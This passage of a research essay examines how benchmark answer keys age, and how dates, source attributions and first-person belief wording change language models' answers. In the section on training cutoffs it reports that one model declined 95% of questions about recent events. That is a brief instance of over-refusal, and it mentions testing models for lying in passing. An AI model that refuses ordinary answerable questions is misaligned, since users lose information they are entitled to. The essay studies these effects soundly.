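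A more serious criticism of the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether they improved on that price. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none did reliably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Even if the answer keys are sound, a good score on these questions may therefore mainly show that a forecaster knows when to keep the market price, rather than measure independent judgment.

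### When a forecast of the source is a forecast of the fact

For published figures, naming the source reduces a question's validity only slightly. A model can't recall the figure the BLS will publish next month, so it has to estimate what is happening to employment, and perhaps how the BLS's survey tends to err. Investors also care about the first figure itself, because they have to react to it the day it comes out.

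This wording can penalize an accurate forecaster. Suppose she had recognized in May 2025 that hiring had nearly stopped and had given an 80% chance to job growth below 50,000. Her penalty would have been 0.64 on the June figure and 0.04 on the August one. Such bad luck should average out over many months if revisions go up as often as down, but the benchmark revision of February 2026 lowered the figures for eleven of 2025's twelve months and cut the year's total job growth from 584,000 to 181,000. A forecaster whose view of the economy was more accurate than the BLS's early estimates would have kept losing points for it.

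The gap between what the question measures and the event itself is much larger when the source is a party to the dispute. Venezuela's electoral council answered to the government whose survival was at stake, so Manifold's question was in effect about whether that government would let the council announce a defeat. That is reasonable to forecast, but it isn't the same as forecasting the vote. Someone who correctly predicted a landslide for González but assumed an honest count would have been marked wrong, while someone who believed that Maduro was popular would have been marked right.

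The BLS is also part of the government, and Trump wanted more favorable numbers from it. It differs from the council because it kept publishing numbers he disliked, along with its methods and its reasons for each revision. If a future administration dictated the job figures, Kalshi's contract could still settle without dispute, while its traders forecast what the White House wanted to announce.

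## AI benchmarks that fix a date and a source for each answer

Unlike forecasting questions, most AI benchmark questions already have an answer when they are written, but that answer can go out of date. SelfAware, a question set released in 2023, asks for the world's most populous country, and its answer key gives China. The right answer is now India, and a model that answers India loses a point.

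In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in five widely used benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, those with a checkable answer that can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, they looked up the current answers with an automated search of Wikipedia and the wider web. A model then judged whether each current answer matched the recorded one. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

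| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated, among those | Outdated, among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Some of this apparent ageing comes from search errors. Annotators who checked 105 of the retrieved answers judged about 90% of them accurate and agreed with each other only moderately.

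The BoolQ figure of 63.8% also conflicts with other results in the study. Where the key and the current answer differ, a model's reply can match at most one of them. If they differ on 63.8% of the items, a model's score against the key and its score against current facts can add up to at most 136%. GPT-4o-mini scored 73% and 78%, a total of 151%. Either the 63.8% is wrong or the model that compared the answers gave inconsistent judgments. The figures for BoolQ and Natural Questions also match one tested model's accuracy on those benchmarks to two decimal places, so they may have been copied by mistake.

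An old answer key can still distort a comparison between models. On TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched current facts 51% of the time and the old key 36% of the time. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 25% and 33%. Over the whole benchmark, the old key therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 3 points and raised Llama 3 8B's by about 1.5.

### Leaving out facts that change

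Adding "in 2020" to the population question would have kept its answer key correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 short questions that models answer from memory. Each question must give the time, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?", unless the fact is static, like the capital of France. A Wikipedia page must also support every answer, because developers have probably all trained their models on Wikipedia.

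The researchers started with questions that reflect what many users want to know. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers using a search tool, and the researchers kept those supported by a Wikipedia page in its search results. They then gave the questions to five open-weight models without search and removed any question that any of the models got right.

Three annotators checked each remaining question-answer pair. They searched the web for evidence, found a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer, and judged whether the question met the rules. They corrected faulty pairs that needed only a small change, and another annotator reviewed each correction. Cheng and colleagues do not say how often the annotators agreed.

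The rule about stable facts is easy to break. One of the four printed examples is "cristian mijares record", with the answer "59 wins, 9 losses, and 2 draws". Mijares is a boxer and the question has no date, so the answer stays right only if he never fights again. Another example asks for the boiling point of triphosgene and accepts anything from 203 to 206 °C, which sensibly allows for small differences between reference works.

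Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% of the questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 63%, GPT-5 56% and Claude 4.5 Opus 31%. Their developers have since released newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro both drafted the answers and graded the replies. Grading bias towards Gemini models is unlikely, because a mixed panel of graders from three developers produced the same ranking. The drafting could still have helped those models, because the annotators saw only questions that Gemini could answer from Wikipedia with a search tool.

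### Dating the verdict instead

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents JSFactCheckBench, a benchmark that keeps facts that change and dates its verdicts. It starts from 85 questions about misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media. The answers to 46% of these questions can change over time. The researchers collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven models, split them into single claims, and had 1,913 claims left after cleaning.

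The model being tested must label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". One claim is that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee. The answer key marks it "refuted" as of 15 February 2026, the day the researchers collected the evidence. The key also includes the sentence that refutes the claim and an identifier for the page it came from.

Evidence can come only from a list of 1,397 web domains that the researchers fixed before searching. The list covers Japanese government bodies, universities, registered companies, members of the national newspaper association, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly on topics such as politics and disasters. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites, which might have stated the verdict directly.

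Three professional annotators judged every claim. They read up to ten pages in a given order, stopped at the first page that settled the claim, and recorded the link and the passage. If one annotator found support or a refutation and the others found too little information, that annotator's verdict was used. If annotators disagreed between "supported" and "refuted", the majority vote decided. Annotation cost about $7.50 per claim.

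To test the labels, two more annotators judged 50 of the claims. All three sets of labels agreed on factuality for 94% of these claims and on importance to the original question for 96%. The new annotators received the passage used to decide each original label, so the agreement shows that people read the same evidence the same way, as Rashkin and colleagues also found, but not that another team would have picked the same page.

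Niwa and colleagues tested six models and scored them by macro-F1, an average of accuracy-like scores for the three labels. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores about 0.31.

| What the model received with the claim | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| The deciding passage | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages, including that passage | 0.46 | 0.71 |

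The models did worse on the most important claims, those that directly answered the question. Given the relevant page, Sonnet 5 got 67% of these right, compared with 77% of supplementary claims.

### A source in the question or a source in the key

Both benchmarks give the model a plain question or claim and name the source only in the answer key, as evidence for the grader. The grader can therefore check the key against a document, which nobody could do with the key that Casademunt and colleagues built from another model's answers. Because the model isn't asked to report what Wikipedia or a Japanese ministry says, its reply still shows what it takes to be true.

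Niwa and colleagues define "supported" differently depending on whether they supply evidence. Without evidence, their prompt defines it as meaning that the statement is correct. With evidence, it means that the evidence shows the statement is correct, and the prompt tells the model not to rely on outside knowledge. Adding evidence therefore turns a plain item into an attributed one, even though the claim and the answer key stay the same. The higher scores with a passage measure how well models read, and are weak evidence of what they believe.

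A source in the answer key is useful only if it is good evidence for the claim. Suppose someone built an American version of JSFactCheckBench, with government domains on the approved list, and included the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The White House page would qualify as a source. If it came up first in the search results, all three annotators would open it, find the claim stated outright, and stop. They would all mark the claim "supported", and the agreement figure would not show that other authorities disagree.

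The procedure for FACTS Parametric is better at catching such a conflict. Its annotators search the web at large and mark an answer "inaccurate" if they find both supporting and contradicting information, as they would for a plain error. The question is then removed from the test unless a simple correction fixes it. Ren and colleagues also drop debated topics from their test of lying. So a hidden source gives a plain question a firm answer key when the evidence is good, but it doesn't produce a fair key for a disputed claim.

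If a claim says that something has not happened, such as that an agency has not made an announcement, and none of the collected pages mentions the event, the Japanese annotators mark the claim "supported", whereas the answer to an attributed item would be "not stated". The annotators' rule is reasonable for events that the press would certainly report, but ten pages is a small sample for anything obscure.

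Sometimes a question has to name its source because two answers would otherwise be right. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, had a language model write 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that changed between editions. Their questions about older editions use the wording "According to the xxx guideline issued in" a given year, "which option do you think is correct?" Without the source and year, a grader couldn't tell which edition's advice counts.

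The models' accuracy on old editions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. GPT-5 correctly answered 80% of the questions about current editions and 38% of those about old ones, and a set of search tools raised these scores to 85% and 52%. Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget older medical knowledge. Another possible explanation is the wording, which combines "according to", referring to the guideline, with "do you think", referring to the model's opinion. A model that picks today's treatment for a 2018 guideline may lack the older information, or it may be responding to "do you think". The scores can't distinguish missing knowledge from this kind of task confusion.

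### Do models use the date?

A date in a prompt helps only if the model uses it. When Niwa and colleagues added the reference date to their prompts, scores changed by up to 0.063. The change was statistically significant for three of the six models, though not in every test condition. It was not significant in any condition for GPT-5.1, Sonnet 5 or LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model.

The researchers suggest that the three affected models may associate their knowledge with time, but the scores are only weak evidence for this. One of the three, Qwen3-Swallow, never scored higher with the date than without it, so its significant change must have been a drop. In addition, more than half of the original questions have stable answers, so the date shouldn't matter for them.

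The date in a prompt can matter even when the question doesn't depend on time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models standard test questions of this kind and changed only the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They tried every day of 2024 and compared each model's best day with its worst.

| Task | Average gap between best and worst date | Largest gap |
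|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Math problems | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Writing code | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

These gaps look large partly because they compare the two most extreme days of a year. In a test of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average score. Rewording the system prompt had an effect of the same size, and shuffling the answer options had nearly the same effect. No date consistently raised or lowered scores across models and datasets. The date seems to have a small, random effect on answers the model gave with low confidence.

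Users can't always remove the date from a model's prompt. OpenAI adds it to GPT-5.1's instructions without showing them, and that model's score on one set of 198 hard science questions varied by up to 4 points within a single week. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise testers to delete the date where they can, and otherwise to fix and report it. If a score moves by two or three points when a tester adds a date to an item, that doesn't show that the model understood the date.

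To show that a model uses the date, a test needs facts that changed on a known day and similar facts that didn't. Vietnam has had both since 1 July 2025, when it reduced its 63 provinces to 34 but left some places unchanged. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests 67 models on which province various old addresses belong to, with the correct answers taken from official tables.

At least 20 of the models could name the new province for at least half of the affected addresses when the question mentioned the reform. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. Adding "as of" and a recent month, with no mention of the reform, raised this share to 100% for six of the 20, an effect far too large to be random disturbance.

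Where the date appeared also mattered. With step-by-step reasoning off, GPT-6 still mostly answered from the old map when the system prompt gave today's date. Putting an "as of" date in the question cut the share of its answers that were purely outdated by 74 percentage points. With reasoning on, seven of eight models gave no purely outdated answers when the question included the date.

Including a date in the question can also mislead models. When given one, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began assigning unchanged places to neighbouring provinces, and their accuracy on those places fell by about 20 points. They seem to have treated the date as a sign that something had changed.

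These results complicate defining a model's belief as the answer it consistently gives to a neutral question. Many models consistently give the old province when asked neutrally, but the new one when the question includes a date. Part of the reason may be that naming an abolished district leads models to answer from the old map. Still, for facts that change, an undated question partly measures which period the model assumes, so even a plain question about such a fact should include a date.

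Past dates appear to be harder for models to use. For each year from 2000 to 2026, Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with old and new medical recommendations according to the latest guideline as of that year. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new in the right year for under 4% of the guideline pairs. This figure probably overstates the weakness, because the ideal answers include "yes" to the old advice for every year before the update, even years before the old guideline came out.

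### When the date is later than the training data

A language model learns from text collected up to a date called its training cutoff. If the date in a question is later than the cutoff, the model can't have learned the answer in training and can get it right only by using a search tool or guessing.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, use this limit to estimate when a model's training data end. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, extract about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published from 2021 to 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 about events that nobody could reliably have predicted, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 also scores each tested model's reply from 0 to 2 against the recorded answer. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on 500 questions (Cohen's kappa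 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and look for sudden drops. An algorithm divides the sequence into stretches with similar scores, and a penalty for each extra division stops it from reacting to every bad week. The dates it finds often differ from what developers and models report:

| Model | Cutoff according to its developer | Cutoff according to the model | Drops detected |
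|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor way to find it. The developer's date can also be misleading, since GPT-OSS-120B did badly on events from the ten months before its stated cutoff.

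Pęzik and colleagues think the earlier of two drops may mark the end of one stage of training. But at least twelve of their models, from nine developers, have their first drop in February 2023, and nine companies probably did not all end a training stage that month. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text that all the companies collect, seems more likely.

Refusals also affect the scores. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions, compared with 32% for GPT-OSS-120B. A model trained to decline questions about recent events would score like one that had never read about them.

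On the medical guidelines, accuracy declined gradually for newer editions, with no sudden fall at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because authors have had less time to cite them. An item dated shortly before a model's cutoff may therefore test how much people had written about an event by the cutoff.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's training cutoff to separate two kinds of wrong answer. A model that names Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 has made an avoidable mistake if its training data extend past his departure. If a coach left after the data ended, naming him was correct at the cutoff, and only newer information could have helped. The same distinction applies to a model that answers "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism according to the CDC's page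 as of 20 November 2025. If its training data end in October 2025, the answer was right at that point, but if they run well into 2026, the model has failed to learn the change to the page or to use it.

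## Prompts that tell a model to answer according to Wikipedia

Models sometimes ignore the date in a question, and naming a source can also change their answers in ways the question writer didn't intend. Research on this goes back to *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023), which added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to ordinary factual questions. The phrases were meant to reduce invented facts by steering models towards text they had memorised from a reliable source, not to turn the questions into attributed items.

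One of their questions is where in the digestive tract starch digestion begins. The answer is the mouth, whether or not the prompt includes "according to Wikipedia". Their prompts name the source to suggest where to find the answer, whereas the source in an attributed item is part of the question.

### Measuring how much an answer quotes

To see whether the phrases worked, the researchers devised the QUIP-Score (short for "quoted information precision"). It is the share of short character sequences in an answer Y that also occur in a chosen body of text C:

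QUIP(Y; C) = (sequences of n characters in Y that occur in C) / (all sequences of n characters in Y)

They set n at 25, which is about five words, and used a copy of Wikipedia as C.

Suppose n is 5 and C is the single sentence "Pluto is a dwarf planet". The answer "Pluto is a planet" contains 13 five-character sequences, from "Pluto" to "lanet". Ten of them occur in C, and the three that span the place where "dwarf" is missing don't. The answer therefore scores 10/13, or 77%, even though it contradicts the source. Longer sequences make high scores for contradictory answers rarer, but the score still measures shared wording rather than agreement with the source.

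Whole Wikipedia pages score 99.9%, while documents from a large mixed collection of training text average 17%, so a score of 17% is not evidence of deliberate quoting.

### Quoting more or less on request

The researchers tried eight phrases that pointed ChatGPT to Wikipedia and three that pointed it elsewhere. Because many answers were too short to score, they had the model add an explanation and scored that. These are some of the results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries:

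| Phrase added to the question | QUIP-Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8% | 27.6% |
| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% |

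Weller and colleagues conclude that prompts can increase or decrease how much a model quotes from a source. But telling ChatGPT to avoid Wikipedia lowered its score for overlap with Wikipedia's wording by less than a point, while telling it to use Reddit lowered the score by more than six. On another set of questions, the instruction to avoid Wikipedia raised the score slightly. If the model could identify which of its facts came from Wikipedia, it could have left them out, and the instruction to avoid Wikipedia should have had the largest effect. A simpler explanation is that each name prompts a style of writing. An encyclopedic sentence shares more wording with Wikipedia than a chatty one does, even if both state the same fact.

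Most of the phrases hardly changed how often ChatGPT was right. The exception, a promise of a direct quote, lowered accuracy by 5 points here and by nearly 8 on TriviaQA. The highest and lowest scores in the table, 34.8% and 27.6%, come from the same questions, source and answer key. Anyone comparing questions that name a source should therefore keep the source phrase identical, because its wording alone can change a score by 7 points.

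The effect varied with the model and the subject. The accuracy of Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose by about a fifth on Natural Questions, but the phrase did not make the smallest models quote more. ChatGPT quoted more when the people or things in a question and its answer often appeared together in training text. The method also worked for other sources. On questions about US tax law, pointing the model to the tax code tripled its quoting score from 4.4% to 13.3% and raised its accuracy from 52% to 55%.

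When the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they found invented claims in 6% of those with the highest scores and 20% of those with the lowest. Quoting is therefore a good sign on average, but an individual answer can quote more and still be wrong. One of their examples is itself an attributed question: "According to Smokey The Bear, Remember only you can what?" The right answer is "prevent forest fires", but GPT-J, a small model, answered "Only you can see me". With the Wikipedia phrase added, its explanation shared more wording with Wikipedia, but its answer was still wrong ("Only you can remember").

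### Training a model to quote

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) went further and trained models to quote. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program ranks them by QUIP-Score, so nobody has to label them by hand. The program then picks two answers of similar length that clearly differ in how much they quote, and the model learns to prefer the one that quotes more.

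On Natural Questions, this raised the score of Llama 2 7B from 34.9% to 54.5%, while the best phrase from the earlier study raised it only to 36.2%. The behavior also carried over to questions from a Reddit forum, which the model had not seen in training. The model's results on a test of common misconceptions improved by about a tenth, and its scores on four general benchmarks fell by less than two points each.

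Quoting makes an answer easier to check, because a reader can search Wikipedia for the copied words. Before training, the model named LeBron James as the player with the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. Afterwards, it answered largely in Wikipedia's wording and named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who has won six. But as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the score doesn't distinguish a few long quotations from many short ones, and a five-word match may be a stock phrase.

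The trained model also doesn't name the page it is quoting. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) and *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describe ways to train models to do this. The simplest method in *Cite Pretrain* trains the model on each document together with its title, so that it learns to predict the title from the text. A second round of training then teaches it to cite titles when it answers, choosing only from a list of real ones. The need for these extra steps suggests that ordinary training doesn't give a model a dependable record of where its information came from.

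### Knowing what a particular source said

Answering an attributed item requires linking a position to its source, which is a different ability from reproducing the source's text. A model can state a party's position without being able to reproduce any document that contains it, and it can quote the party's manifesto at length without being able to identify which party wrote it. Political parties are useful for testing this because they publish positions on the same questions and often disagree.

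*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gave 39 models a proposition, a German party and an election year, and asked whether the party agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The answer key is firm because it consists of 4,788 positions that 64 parties themselves submitted to the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting-advice website, for the federal elections of 2013 to 2025.

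The best two models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini, got 67.1% right. Always answering "agree" would have scored 47.5%. The ten best models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Even 67% may overstate what these models remember, because someone who knows only that a party is on the left can guess its view of a wealth tax, much as Americans used a stereotype of climate scientists to guess what they believe. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can tell when a party has given no position. *MÖVE* (2026) explains that all such propositions were removed.

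Giving a model access to documents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Polistemics* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models that retrieve documents or are already in public use deviated from parties' official positions by 25% to 54%.

Naming other sources in a question can also change whether a model seems to know one source's position. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasise issues such as welfare and the environment. The answer key came from researchers who had coded what share of each party's manifesto deals with each issue.

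| Task | Models | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party, out of four, that emphasises an issue most | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Place one named party on a four-level scale | 22.4% | 37.9% |

The models could often tell the parties apart, but when asked about one party alone, they did worse than always giving the same answer. When the prompt included the correct levels, placement accuracy rose to 95.6%, which Attia and Chudziak take as evidence that the models could use the scale but had lacked the facts. However, a model can copy a level from the prompt without understanding it, so the result may not show that the models could use the scale. The answer key counts an issue as a "core priority" if it fills over 10% of the manifesto, and someone who knows the party well could easily choose a different threshold. Still, a test that names one source per question may miss a model's ability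 to tell sources apart.

### The same text under another name

Naming a source can also change how a model judges a text in its prompt. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. All four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author. The others credited the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

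When no author was given, the models' average agreement with the statements was mostly above 90%. Crediting the same statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 points over all topics and 24 on international relations. On that topic, agreement fell by 14 points in Grok 2, 5 in Mistral and 3 in o3-mini, though Mistral's drop could be due to chance. The label sometimes raised agreement, as it did slightly for DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral on the war in Gaza.

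DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement favouring Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a plea for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the plea was attributed to an American. Germani and Spitale infer that the models treat people as likely to share their government's position and rate a statement lower when it doesn't fit. Two striking examples can't show that this explains the averages, but in both, the model answered something close to "Would this author say that?" when asked whether it agreed. This is roughly the reverse of task confusion, in which a model judges the claim instead of reporting the holder's view.

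News outlets' names have a similar influence. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose one of three articles on each of 3,855 news events. The articles came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, models chose right-leaning articles more often if they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

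A model can even treat the same source differently depending on which name is used for it. In a separate test with matched news stories, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts so that the reputations of real outlets would not affect the results. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on a fact such as a fictional person's date of birth. The models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's.

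These preferences persist in newer models. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that search the web for products, hotels or research papers. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same product 27 points more often when it was labeled with the name of a website the model preferred than when it was labeled with one the model avoided. For research papers, the difference was 14 points.

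Their training experiment suggests that such preferences can begin as reasonable inferences from a source's good track record. They trained three small models on pairs of products labelled with invented shop names, and one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs. When the models then chose between two equally good products, they picked that shop's 70% to 75% of the time. Trusting a civil registry over an anonymous account is also sensible when nothing else is known, but the source's reliability is irrelevant in an attributed item.

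None of these four studies asked models to report a source's position, so they are only indirect evidence about questions worded "according to source X". But if a name can change a model's judgment of a text it has just read, it could easily affect what the model reports from memory.

### When two items differ only in the source

If a model answers more questions correctly about the FBI's view of the origin of COVID-19 than about the view of SAGO, the WHO's panel of experts, the reason may be that the FBI's position appeared more often in its training text, not that the model favours the American agency. Or the model may know both positions equally well and answer differently because one name suggests American law enforcement and the other suggests the United Nations. Two questions that are identical except for the source's name may therefore differ in both difficulty and political cue.

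Putting the relevant document in the prompt helps to separate these explanations. The model then has the information it needs, so if the gap disappears, missing knowledge probably caused it. If a gap remains, the tester can present the same passage under two different source names. The correct answer is the same both times, so if the model's answers differ consistently, the name caused the difference. Made-up organisations are safer for this test than real ones, because a model given SAGO's text under the FBI's name may respond that the FBI never wrote it.

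The press release on Germani and Spitale's study, published by the German science news service idw, recommends asking the same question with and without a source. Paired items use the same idea, but adding a source changes two things, since the question now has a source and that source has a reputation. The study's rating experiment controlled for this by including "a person" as an author. When the prompt includes the passage, the equivalent control is a third version worded "according to this report", which refers to the same text without identifying its author.

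In a test of lying, the neutral question and the pressure prompt should also name the same source, or neither should name one. If the neutral question names no author and the pressure prompt attributes the claim to a Chinese one, the attribution alone could change a model's answer as sharply as DeepSeek Reasoner's rating changed, from 85% to 0%. The tester would then mistake the effect of the attribution for a contradiction between what the model believes and what it says.

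## A benchmark on which models check the claim instead of reporting the belief

A source's name can distort a model's answer, and so can the model's own assessment of the claim. A model that treats a claim as false may answer "no" even when the question was only whether somebody believes it. This task confusion is easiest to study when users state their beliefs in the prompt, because a mistake then can't come from missing information about what the user believes.

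### The KaBLE questions

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a benchmark for this called KaBLE, short for "Knowledge and Belief Evaluation". It uses 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. The false ones are altered versions of true ones. In one of them, Pope Urban III calls the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. (It was Urban II, and the rulers were Muslim.)

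The benchmark has 13 tasks with 1,000 questions each. Some ask whether a statement is true, and others ask whether a person believes or knows it. Two of the tasks differ only in the question at the end:

- "I believe that X. Is it true that X?"
- "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?"

The answer to the second question is "yes" whatever X is, so nobody needs an authority on X to mark it. The question works like an attributed item whose source document is a single sentence in the prompt.

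Suzgun and colleagues first tested 15 models. When asked whether someone held a false belief, the models answered correctly 54.4% of the time if the belief was the user's own and about 80.7% of the time if it was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X".

The version published in a journal in November 2025 covers 24 models. These are its main averages, from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025):

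| Measure | Models older than GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when the user's belief is false instead of true | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when another person's belief is false instead of true | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost stopped making the mistake about Mary, but they still made it about the user almost as often as older models did. They can evidently tell a belief from a fact, so the problem must have something to do with beliefs stated in the first person.

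James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that the claim is a myth instead of answering "10%".

Some of these errors may come from reasonable readings of an odd question. People rarely ask others what they themselves believe, so a model could easily read "Do I believe that X?" as "Am I right to believe that X?" The question about Mary doesn't have this second meaning. Zou's version is harder to misread this way, because it asks for a number that he has just given.

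This is mildly encouraging for attributed items, since an institution is a third party like Mary. But people don't expect Mary to be an authority on the Crusades, and a model may well respond differently when a public agency gets something wrong.

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested how much the results depend on the word "believe". They replaced it with 17 other expressions, such as "think", "am certain" and "was told", and ran all 1,000 statements with each. They used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families.

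For each expression, they calculated the accuracy on true claims minus the accuracy on false ones. This gap would be zero for a model that only reported what the user had said.

| Expression | Average gap |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that X" | +50 points |
| "I am certain that X" | +49 points |
| "I believe that X" | +28 points |
| "I seriously doubt that X" | −14 points |

The averages hide large differences between models. For "believe", the gap was 3 points in Gemma 3 27B and 61 in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B.

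The gap is negative for "seriously doubt" because the models said "yes" more often when the user doubted something false (69.1% of the time) than when the user doubted something true (54.4%). If they were only answering whether X is true, they would say "no" to false claims here as well, and the gap would stay positive. This suggests that some of their answers were about whether the user was right.

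The largest gap, for "vaguely remember", is harder to interpret. In ordinary English, nobody can remember that Urban III called the First Crusade, because he didn't. A model that answers "no" to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" may therefore be using the verb correctly, so the 50-point gap probably overstates the confusion.

The expressions closest to attribution are "I was told that X" and "I read online that X". Nguyen and Salim group them with "vaguely remember" as evidential expressions, and report that the gap in this group stayed strongly positive. So telling a model that a claim came from somewhere else doesn't seem to stop it from judging the claim. But both expressions differ from an attributed item, because neither identifies who made the claim, and the question is about what happened to the user.

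The user's stated confidence also affects accuracy. In the five largest models, accuracy stayed at 73% or higher when users said they were 0% to 80% confident. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims changed by less than 5 points. Official bodies often state their positions without hedging. If the same pattern holds for them, models would report a wrong position less accurately when it is stated flatly than when it is hedged.

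### Evidence that models answer a different question

To find out why the models failed, Nguyen and Salim had another language model sort 9,000 of the reasoning traces by main strategy. It labelled 42.9% as fact-checking. On a separate sample, its labels for this category agreed closely with the researchers' own (Cohen's kappa 0.88).

For example, given "I suppose that" and the claim about Urban III, Gemma 3 12B began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It listed the historical errors and answered "no". Fact-checking traces led to the right answer on 25.1% of false claims, compared with 75.8% for the other traces.

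This doesn't prove that fact-checking causes the errors, because some wordings could provoke both. The researchers therefore added an instruction to the prompt that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The one that forbade it told the model that "your job is not fact checking" but to answer the question about the user's stated belief. These are the scores on false claims:

| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
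|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

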